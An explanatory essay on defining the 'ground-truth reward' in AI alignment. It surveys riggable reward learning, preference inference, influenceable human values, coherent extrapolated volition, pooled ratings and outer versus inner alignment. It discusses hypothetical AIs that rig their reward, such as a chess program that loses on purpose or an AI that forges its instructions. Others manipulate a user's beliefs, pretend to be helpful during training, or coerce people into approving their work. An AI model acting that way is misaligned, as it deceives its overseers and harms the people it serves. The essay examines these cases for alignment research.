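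If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact about the world. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

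The main theorem is that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, though the counterpart may be defined over a larger set of environments. Both give the same predictions about what the AI will observe and the same average reward function after every complete history, so the same policies are optimal. An AI with an unriggable process therefore acts as if it were learning about a fixed standard.

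However, perhaps nobody would choose that standard. In the example where the parents answer independently, the counterpart that Armstrong and colleagues construct uses 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both parents would say "banker". They also describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the program has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win either way, but the program will still make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

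Riggable processes are worse. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the AI to accept a guaranteed loss according to every reward function it might learn, as the child did.

They also propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an AI to maximise the reward function that they will put in an envelope in an hour, the AI can write one and put it in the envelope itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function they *would have* put there had they never switched it on, it learns nothing about that function by forging a note.

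In one small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An ordinary learning agent avoided asking them because it could count half of the banker reward until it asked. It went straight for the money and scored −0.1 by the correct reward function. An agent using the counterfactual rule scored 0.9.

The counterfactual rule has two drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking". A rule based on what Marta would have said without the AI also ignores anything worthwhile she learns by talking to it.

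### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

Even if people have a fixed θ, their behaviour may not reveal it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can produce that behaviour with a suitable planner.

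A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want to be rich and overestimate his chances, or he may enjoy a few days of hope. He may also want to be poor but plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what would make him poor. Watching him for longer can't rule this out, because in every situation he would act exactly like a man trying to get rich.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that simplicity doesn't help here. Putting one minus sign in front of the man's reward function and another inside his planner turns the sensible account of him into its opposite, so the two accounts are about equally simple. An account that says he values doing exactly what he does is probably simpler than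 either, because it doesn't have to describe his biases separately. Part of this argument is informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect the same result in any reasonable language.

An AI therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time, for example that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

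The result is therefore a weak reason to doubt that people have preferences, but it means that an AI's conclusions about those preferences depend partly on assumptions its designers choose. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid this, because what they say is also behaviour, and the AI has to assume something about how their words relate to their preferences.

### Ratings that contradict each other

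If a rater's errors are random, contradictions between her ratings do little harm, since the errors cancel out as she gives more of them.

A rater's inconsistencies don't cancel out if they are systematic. Suppose she prefers essay A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it has better evidence, and C to A because it is funnier, each 80% of the time. A reward model that gives each essay a single value fits these choices best by giving all three the same value. It therefore predicts that she will choose each essay in a pair 50% of the time, as if she were indifferent, although she has a strong preference in every comparison.

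It is harder to say how often real raters are like this. Wu's experiment with secretly swapped choices suggests that many of them don't have firm preferences, but a direct test would give the same rater the same pair on different days. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes human feedback as biased and inconsistent over time but doesn't measure either problem. It mentions people who eat a doughnut after saying that they wouldn't want to. Averaging the two judgements would give the doughnut a value that the person never assigned to it. To treat one judgement as an error, designers have to decide whether to trust what the person said beforehand or what they chose when the doughnut was in front of them.

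### When an AI can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study what alignment could mean if θ isn't fixed. In their model, a person's state of mind can change over time, the AI can influence it, and each state of mind has its own reward function.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At present, Bob would score each conspiracy theory the AI shows him −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further one +100. If the AI stops, his original views return. Suppose this lasts five days and doing nothing scores 0. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the AI should maximise.

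| Definition | Whose wants count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Shows him theories every day (−100 + 4 × 100 = 300) | Rewards the AI for creating wants that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to all five days | Shows him theories every day (5 × 100 = 500) | Ignores all his earlier objections |
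| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Can lock in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the AI | Nothing | Gives up on helping him to develop better wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the AI mustn't alter how they develop | Nothing | May rule out nearly every action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
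| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of Bob | Nothing | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of Bob considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

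Serving a person's initial wants seems safe because changing those wants does not in itself benefit the AI, but it can still make the person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues argue that training chatbots on human ratings resembles the "final reward" definition, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If reading the answer changes a rater's opinions in a way that makes her like it more, she will rate it higher.

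We can't tell which influence is acceptable from the scores alone. Suppose a girl hates the idea of piano lessons, but an AI tutor gets her through the first one and she loves all the others. If she gives the lessons the same scores Bob gives the conspiracy theories, the two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people would approve of the tutor. Carroll and colleagues also make the general point that the right answer may not be identifiable from the formal structure of the problem.

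They doubt that a person has a single "true reward function". The weaknesses of their eight definitions partly support this doubt but don't prove it correct, since a ninth might do better. Their working definition of a person's reward function is whatever the best available method would learn from her at that moment. This makes change easy to find, because the result may depend on whether she is hungry, upset or misinformed, while her underlying values may stay the same. R* could exist even if those values change too, because everything Bob ever wants is part of the world trajectory, and a function of the trajectory can take all of it into account. But the designers would have to decide how much each version of Bob counts, and they couldn't use Bob's feedback to decide that without first favouring one of the versions.

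John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that human reward signals, such as pleasure and disappointment, are evidence about a person's values. This applies the evidence view within a single mind. The girl who comes to love the piano may have discovered from her enjoyment that she values music. Someone who feels blissful after taking a drug doesn't have to conclude that she values it, because she knows the drug caused the feeling.

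De Font-Reaulx also separates reward from value, but relates them differently. He calculates an outcome's value by adding its own reward to the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam dislikes injections, so a flu vaccination has a reward of −2. If it lowers her chance of flu by 20 percentage points, and flu would be 100 worse for her than staying well, the vaccination's value to her is −2 + 0.2 × 100 = 18. An AI that mistook this 18 for the reward of the injection itself might offer her injections every day.

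In this formula, reward is part of value, so a drug that makes an experience more rewarding also makes it more valuable. If reward is only evidence of value, the feeling the drug produces can be misleading. Then something other than the feeling has to determine what the person values, such as what she would conclude after careful reflection. Unless we specify what that is, we can't say whether the AI changed Bob's values or helped him discover them.

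## Which human judgement a reward should agree with

Careful reflection is only one possible standard for what a person wants. Anyone who says a reward should agree with what people want has to specify who judges, when, and what the judge knows. Different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same piece of work.

Ruth is a keen hill walker of 60 with a worn-out hip. A conventional implant would last for life, but recovery would take months and she would have to give up her longest walks. Her hospital's AI recommends a new type of implant instead. Within a week she is walking without pain, and she spends nine happy years in the hills. In the tenth year the implant breaks up and damages the bone, and she needs crutches from then on.

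| Judgement | What the judge knows | Verdict on the AI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's rating a week after surgery | The AI's explanation and a painless week | Excellent |
| Ruth's rating after ten years | That the implant failed | Poor |
| A fully informed Ruth's, before surgery | All the relevant facts | Depends on whether the facts include the outcome |
| Ruth's after long reflection | The facts, and arguments about how to weigh them | Depends on what she comes to value |
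| The hospital's, by its stated intention to get patients walking within a month | How soon she walked | Complete success |

The later rating uses more evidence than the early one, but it can penalise good advice that had an unlucky outcome. Say the new implant is worth 10 to Ruth if it lasts and 2 if it fails, while the conventional one is worth 7. If new implants fail in 2% of patients, choosing one is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 2 = 9.84 on average, so the AI advised her well. Her rating of 2 penalises that advice, but the ratings of many patients will average 9.84, and training on them still favours the right implant. Averaging doesn't help if the material breaks up in every patient after ten years. Every rating before then would be 10, and all the data would support the wrong implant.

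"Fully informed" is ambiguous for the same reason. If it means that Ruth knows the odds, she accepts the new implant, but if it means that she knows what will happen to her, she refuses it. These judgements don't really conflict, because R* scores the trajectory in which her implant fails, while a policy of recommending the implant should get the average score over everything that might have happened.

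Reflection is different because Ruth can't learn from any further fact about implants whether nine years in the hills were worth a life on crutches afterwards. If she thinks about it for a year and decides they were, the failed implant might be worth 8 to her instead of 2. The AI's plan would then have been right even if the failure had been certain.

### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI might be aligned with. The example of Ruth's hip shows how they can differ.

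| Target | What the AI might do for Ruth | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | She says "get me walking as fast as possible", so it picks the new implant | Literal obedience, as with King Midas and his golden touch |
| Expressed intentions | It gets her walking soon, but not at the price of crutches | She may intend something harmful or rest her intention on a mistake |
| Revealed preferences | She has always chosen quick fixes, so it picks the new implant | People choose things that harm them, and rare choices leave little evidence |
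| Informed preferences | It picks whatever she would want if she were rational and informed | Information is compatible with any aim, including self-harm |
| Interests | It picks whatever is objectively best for her health and independence | Her interests may conflict with what other people are owed |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to, which may mean weighing her surgery against other patients' | Somebody has to choose the values |

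Gabriel also warns that preferences adapt to circumstances. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity may come to accept deprivation. After some years on crutches, Ruth might rate the operation 6 because she no longer expects to walk far. An AI trained on that rating would learn that needing crutches is not very bad.

Old ratings have the opposite defect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes preference training as optimising for preferences as they were when developers collected the data. If they collected Ruth's rating in the first week, training still favours the new implant after hers has failed.

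Gabriel prefers the last of his targets because it can combine the others. An AI might follow Ruth's wishes, for example, unless doing so would harm someone else. He adds that in practice the AI would have to follow people's *beliefs* about value, so designers needn't first settle whether objective values exist. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises his definition of values as too vague to work with. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are merely means to something else. Ruth could then name such a criterion, such as being able to go out alone, and researchers could ask how it affected her choice. Designers could collect these criteria, but they would still need a way to handle conflicts between them.

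### What the designer intended

Byrnes's definition of "alignment" is narrower than most of Gabriel's targets. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its programmer intended it to try to do. This definition is useful in practice because a programmer can often recognise that a reward has gone wrong without a theory of the good. But it also implies, uncomfortably, that if the hospital cared only about how soon patients walk, its AI was perfectly aligned when it recommended Ruth's implant.

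More probably, the managers never thought about the tenth year. If asked whether they would accept crutches later in return for a quick recovery now, they would say no. The sentence they wrote down stated their intention incompletely, and completing it means working out what they would say about cases they hadn't considered, which is already a judgement under better information.

Designers can also intend to defer to someone else's judgement. A hospital may want its AI to do what each patient would want if she understood the risks. The designer's intention then determines whose judgement the reward should agree with, so it doesn't really compete with the other judges. Whether designers should have this power is a separate question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of other people.

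### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Philosophers studied idealised judgement long before anyone proposed it for AI. In 1952, Roderick Firth argued that moral statements are about how an *ideal observer* would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer therefore cares no more about Ruth than about the next patient in the queue. This impartiality suits the question of who should get a scarce operation, but it is less useful for deciding which hip Ruth should want.

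According to Peter Railton's 1986 theory, what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

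It matters that the idealised person advises the real one instead of choosing for herself. A Ruth who knew everything about implants wouldn't need a second opinion, but she would still want the real Ruth, who doesn't know everything, to get one.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for a superintelligent AI that acts for all of humanity. In his opening example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

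Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this beyond missing facts. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree sufficiently. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it isn't part of his extrapolated volition.

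Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only if he didn't have one.

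Telling Ruth that her implant will break is a short-distance extrapolation. Having her think about old age for a year might be a medium-distance one. If her conclusion would depend on which friend she talked to during that year, the extrapolation also has spread.

These quantities affect prohibitions less than commands. Yudkowsky imagines that humanity's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

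He calls the three quantities ad hoc and gives no formula for them. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. Even CEV's basic terms, such as "know more", seem to depend on value judgements. Teaching Ruth about implants would clearly help her "know more", but it is less clear that showing her a thousand hours of genuine recordings of patients weeping would.

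### Can one person compare whole lives?

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised a deeper difficulty for ideal advisors, arguing that nobody could occupy the position from which they are supposed to judge. To compare two lives fairly, an advisor has to know what it is like to live each one, and a description may not be enough. But what some lives are like depends partly on the person never having known anything else. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has experienced no other way of life. An advisor who remembers city life can't have that experience.

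Even if the advisor lived one life, forgot it, lived the next, and recovered all her memories at the end, she would still need some standpoint from which to compare the lives. Her temperament at that moment could decide the result.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a person gets from an experience depends on her personality, interests and abilities, and that acquiring so much information would change all of these. If the advisor keeps Ruth's personality, there are lives she can't properly appreciate. If her personality changes, she may be a stranger to Ruth, and it isn't obvious why Ruth should accept her judgement. Sobel adds that the advisor might see ordinary human life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

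The simplest reply is to require less of the advisor. Ruth only has to choose between two hip implants rather than among all possible lives. She would learn most of what she needs by talking to people who have lived with each implant and by trying crutches for a month. This solves much of the problem for ordinary choices, but it helps little with choices about the future of humanity, where the options are whole ways of life.

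Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013 that a kind of parliament could represent several versions of one person, each extrapolated differently. One version of Ruth might have lived the hill-walking years first, and another the years on crutches. Both would reject an implant that fails within a month, but they might disagree about one that fails after nine years. An AI that acts only on their agreement has a partial ranking of trajectories, which leaves some pairs unranked, as the archivist's ranking does with the baptism registers and the poet's letters. Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that CEV can be a method for finding out what to do and doesn't have to define goodness. As a method, it only has to do better than the alternatives, even if it sometimes gives a wrong answer that would refute a definition.

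Yudkowsky's notion of distance partly answers Rosati, since the AI would give less weight to a stranger's positive demands. Yudkowsky recognises the difficulty himself in his example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has to specify the code of an AI. After years of education, Fred might reject so many of his people's beliefs that his present self wouldn't recognise him. But someone raised to believe in slavery might also need years of argument to reject it, and an AI that didn't extrapolate that far would preserve his mistake. The objections are therefore strong against the idea that each person has one complete idealised ranking, but much weaker against the idea that information and time usually improve a judgement.

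### An exact function with a person inside it

In 2012, Paul Christiano turned idealised judgement into a mathematical goal for an AI. He called his essay a formalisation of *indirect normativity*, Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what is good instead of specifying the good directly. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Define a mathematical model h of a particular person at a particular time, for instance as the simplest programs that fit detailed measurements of her brain.
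2. Define a process D in which this model deliberates for an extremely long time in a simulated environment with powerful computers, and finally outputs a function that scores possible outcomes.
3. Give the AI the goal of maximising that function, U = D(h).

Nobody has to run the simulation. The definition specifies one function even if computing it would take longer than the age of the universe, and an AI could still reason about that function. Similarly, nobody can write out 7 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰, but it is easy to prove that the number is odd. An AI might be confident that D(h) gives a low score to a world in which everyone dies, even if the AI doesn't know how D(h) scores outcomes involving hip implants.

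U is both of the things that Towards_Keeperhood contrasted. It assigns a definite score to each trajectory, and a model of a human being decides what that score is. The earlier function F was also defined on trajectories, but its rater lives inside the trajectory, where the AI can reach her:

F(τ) = the rating that Ruth gives in τ
U(τ) = D(h)(τ)

If the AI talks Ruth into rating her failed implant 10, F rises from 2 to 10. U doesn't change, because h describes Ruth as she was before the AI acted, and the value of D(h) is a mathematical fact that the AI can't alter. Armstrong and colleagues call such a goal uninfluenceable. Arbital treats the word "right" similarly, as a function over possible states of the world. The speaker's extrapolated volition fixes that function, and later changes to her brain don't alter it.

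The two readings of "ground-truth reward" are therefore compatible, but U isn't necessarily good. The simulated person begins with the same false beliefs as the real one and has to correct them herself. She might go mad or come to believe a wrong idea that spreads well. A different D gives a different, equally exact U, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections now apply to the choice of D. Christiano has since written that he doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He regards it as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't be terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

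To use it, designers would need the measurements for h, a complete specification of D, and an AI that can reason reliably about a calculation it can't perform. They would also have to connect the outcomes that U scores with the AI's own model of the world, which is the pointers problem again. Even then, U wouldn't be a training signal, because reward code has access only to observations and can't evaluate D(h)(τ). The closest option in training is to give a few raters much more time, information and assistance than usual, and see whether their ratings stop changing. Ratings that are still changing can't be treated as final, and even stable ratings may reflect a shared mistake.

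### Inferring what the operator wants from a world model

Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA, omits the long deliberation. The AI uses its world model to find the agents whose actions helped create it, identifies its operator among them, and infers a utility function from the rule that governs the operator's behaviour. That rule covers situations that never arise, so it contains more information than the operator's observed choices.

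In a simplified version, the AI asks how competent the operator would be if she were pursuing a candidate utility function U. If her policy is π,

g(π | U) = −log₂(the share of random policies that do at least as well as π by U)

Each U then gets a weight proportional to 2^g × 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The AI therefore favours simple aims that the operator pursues well. With invented figures for Ruth, the calculation looks like this:

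| What Ruth might want | K | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| To walk | 20 | 30 | 2¹⁰ |
| Not to walk | 21 | 0 | 2⁻²¹ |
| To do exactly what she does | 60 | 50 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| To walk and to avoid injections | 26 | 38 | 2¹² |

The second row is the kind of hypothesis that Armstrong and Mindermann said simplicity couldn't rule out. It is almost as simple as the first, but it gets almost no weight because nearly every random policy would avoid walking better than Ruth's does. This result depends on the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, which is a sensible normative assumption of the sort they said an AI would need.

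The last row shows the method's weakness: if Ruth consistently avoids injections because of a phobia she would love to lose, the method may count the phobia as one of her values. This is because a systematic error looks like skill at pursuing something else, while random errors lower g for every candidate.

The practical obstacles are larger. K can't be computed exactly, so the AI would need an approximation, and nobody knows how to find all the agents represented inside a large neural network. A chess program, which pursues a simple aim very competently, might look more like an ideal operator than a person does. The AI would also need to be built to pursue the utility function it inferred.

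### What pooled ratings compute

So far the judge has been one person, but companies train chatbots on comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when those people disagree, a reward model trained by the standard method on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

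Suppose raters compare three pieces of advice for patients like Ruth. Sixty percent of them rank the new implant first, the conventional one second and waiting third. The other 40% are more cautious and rank the conventional implant first, waiting second and the new implant last.

| Advice | Raters who prefer it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New implant | 60% over conventional, 60% over waiting | 60% |
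| Conventional implant | 40% over new, 100% over waiting | 70% |
| Waiting | 40% over new, 0% over conventional | 20% |

The reward model scores the conventional implant highest, although most raters prefer the new one. If waiting, which nobody ranks first, were not an option, the new implant would score highest. The majority could also get this result by falsely claiming to prefer waiting to the conventional implant, which would lower the conventional implant's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known property of the Borda count.

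Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. If including the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%, it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but the reward model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Some methods can recover it in special cases, for instance when people disagree only because of random noise that is the same for every answer.

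They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. A standard model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that predicted a range and judged each answer by the bottom of it did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The experiment did not test chatbots trained on these reward models, but it shows that disagreement among raters contains useful information that is lost in a single score. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is still a choice about whose objections count most.

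Yudkowsky doesn't want CEV to settle disagreements by majority vote, and allows that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, the AI should leave the matter alone. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people may never agree on pizza toppings.

The rule for combining wishes can itself be dangerous. One idea is for delegates to bargain, with a randomly chosen delegate taking control if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with this if 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else. If that hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, who would do better to concede almost everything to the spiteful 1% than to risk it. Yudkowsky accepted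 in 2023 that this was more than enough reason not to use the random choice as the starting point for bargaining.

### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers shouldn't aim at anyone's preferences, whether pooled or idealised. They consider an argument for pooling based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern premises, and the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions. The theorem requires each person to have a complete preference ranking, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt, and it doesn't specify the weights. They also think that no developer with a realistic chance of building such an AI would have an incentive to weigh everyone's preferences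 impartially, and they fear a "tyranny of creator values" instead.

Informed preferences help when someone changes her mind because she has learned something, but they give no guidance when her values drift or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, because neither her earlier nor her later self is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention ideal observers and CEV, but think it far from clear how to put them into practice.

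They propose aligning each AI with standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should respect the user's values, admit uncertainty about them, avoid manipulating her, and refuse to harm others. They argue that much existing training already works this way. When a rater says which answer is more harmless, she is applying a standard rather than reporting what she would like to read. Her choice is evidence about that standard, which fits the evidence view of feedback better than the decision view.

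Negotiated standards can also protect a minority. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and pooling their preferences would permit it. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto.

People might not agree on standards either, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agreeing on rules for one kind of AI is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Gabriel similarly thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, perhaps by asking what they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Disagreement does little harm where an AI affects few people besides its user, since each group can have its own AI. Where people haven't actually agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms that people *would* agree on. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a contract,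 but it relies on a hypothetical judgement again, so it raises many of the same questions as ideal advisors.

A standard for medical advice might require the AI to warn Ruth that nobody had tested the new implant for longer than five years, describe the conventional one fairly, and let her choose. Its large advantage over all five of the original judgements is that an inspector could check most of this in the first week, without waiting for the implant to fail or working out what Ruth would think after a year of reflection. The inspector would still need to find out whether the AI had told her everything it knew about the implant. Even if the AI followed the standard perfectly, Ruth might end up on crutches, but she would have accepted the risk knowingly.

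## Situations for which no reward was ever given

Training gives rewards in only a finite number of episodes, and a capable AI will later face choices unlike any of them. The ground-truth reward may or may not have a value in those situations, depending on whether we take it to be a function of world trajectories or of human feedback.

### Which rewards have to be right?

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment, defines outer alignment in a way that requires a reward for every situation the AI could encounter, including those outside the training data. He calls a reward function outer aligned if every policy that maximises its expected value over all these situations, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned. In a later version, which Alex Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely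 hard problems* (2022), a reward function is outer aligned if a model that optimises for it would be desirable.

Other definitions count only the rewards that the AI actually received. A failure is then outer if the training feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the AI generalised badly from it. Byrnes uses the terms roughly this way, sorting failures by whether the AI received a reward for doing the wrong thing.

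Researchers debating these definitions have used the example of a robot whose reward function mistakenly gives +100 for walking into lava, although its training environments contain none. The robot later comes across lava and walks in. By Hubinger's definition, the reward function is at fault, since the policy that maximises it seeks out lava. If only the rewards given in training count, the fault lies in how the robot generalised, since those rewards were all correct.

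### What would the reward have been?

In 2023, Rohin Shah argued that researchers shouldn't try to classify every failure as "outer" or "inner". He describes an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. During training, programmers always judge correctly whether a request is useful, and the AI gets a reward when they merge it. After its release, the AI builds farms where captive people spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.

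If the reward was for how well a change implements the requested feature, the useless requests should get no reward, and the AI generalised badly. If the reward was for getting a programmer to merge the change, they should get full reward, and the designers chose the wrong reward. These are the two readings of "ground-truth reward", and they assign the same rewards throughout training. Shah concludes that classifying the failure requires knowing what reward the designers *would have* given in a situation that never came up, and that somebody has to choose what "would have" means.

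He tried the scenario on more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most called it an outer failure. Almost all of them called a second version an inner failure. In that version, the AI had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful requests only to seem helpful. But the second version just adds a detail to the first, so anyone sure of the second answer should at least have been unsure of the first. Many changed their minds after a short discussion, so their initial answers are better evidence about quick intuitions than about considered views.

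A sharper objection, from a commenter, is that a reward nobody issued can't have influenced the trained model, so it can't explain what the model does. This holds even though designers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward code or asking the raters. In the lava example, deleting the line with the +100 before training would have produced exactly the same robot.

This is right about an AI that has finished learning and doesn't consult its reward code. If an AI keeps learning after release, the mistaken line would affect it the first time the AI stepped in lava. The line would have an effect even sooner in a system that uses its current reward code to score predicted events, as in the designs that Everitt and colleagues studied.

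In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo also starts by asking how the original reward function would score the AI's behaviour in a new environment. He thinks this works when the new environment resembles the old one, as when a Go program that trained against other programs plays a person. When the environments differ more, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human raters.

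Ngo therefore suggests sorting failures by whether they were caused mainly by the rewards the AI received or by its inductive biases, the tendencies that make it generalise from those rewards in one way rather than another. We could ask how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. It was mainly an outer failure if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and mainly an inner one if even large changes would hardly have helped. Ngo admits that both causes contribute to everything an AI does, so the distinction is a matter of degree, but it doesn't require assigning a reward to the human farms.

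### Two rewards that differ only on uploading

Byrnes points out that two variants of "being helpful" might be indistinguishable in training but differ wildly on mind-uploading (scanning a person's brain and running it as a program). Suppose designers train a household assistant for a million episodes, none of which involves uploading. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, give the same rewards in every episode. But for a plan to upload the assistant's owner, whose body wouldn't survive the scan, R₁ gives −100 and R₂ gives +100.

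If training starts from the same settings and uses the same random numbers, it performs the same calculations with either function and produces the same assistant. Other reward functions can fit the training equally well. If it leaves just 20 yes-or-no questions untested, more than a million (2²⁰) reward functions fit it perfectly.

If a programmer typed the −100 into the reward code, R₁ is the ground-truth reward in Byrnes's sense, even though that line never ran. If the rewards came from a person pressing a button, there is no such line. We could ask what she would have pressed, but she might say −100 when she first hears of the plan and +100 after talking to an upload who claims to be happy. The intended reward R* could also determine which reward function is correct. If the designers regard uploading as death, R₁ is correct even though nobody mentioned uploading during training. But if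 their view depends on whether the upload would be conscious, R* may have no settled value either. The assistant's learned value function will produce some estimate for the plan, say +60, but that estimate doesn't make either reward function correct.

So nothing in the training record makes one of them the true reward. Towards_Keeperhood went further, saying it isn't meaningful to speak of an AI internalising the ground-truth reward outside the situations it trained on. That is true if the ground-truth reward is a set of ratings people gave, but not if it is R* and R* has a value in those other situations.

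Byrnes agreed in substance. He sees the same ambiguity in whether an AI cares about the reward button being pressed or about the person pressing it. The two always go together during training, but a more capable AI may find a way to separate them.

### Would a perfect reward be enough?

Towards_Keeperhood imagined a reward that was right everywhere, given by an all-knowing oracle that could tell an AI how good each action was according to people's extrapolated preferences. The AI could explore a little and then always take the action with the best score, so the designers would not need to align its values.

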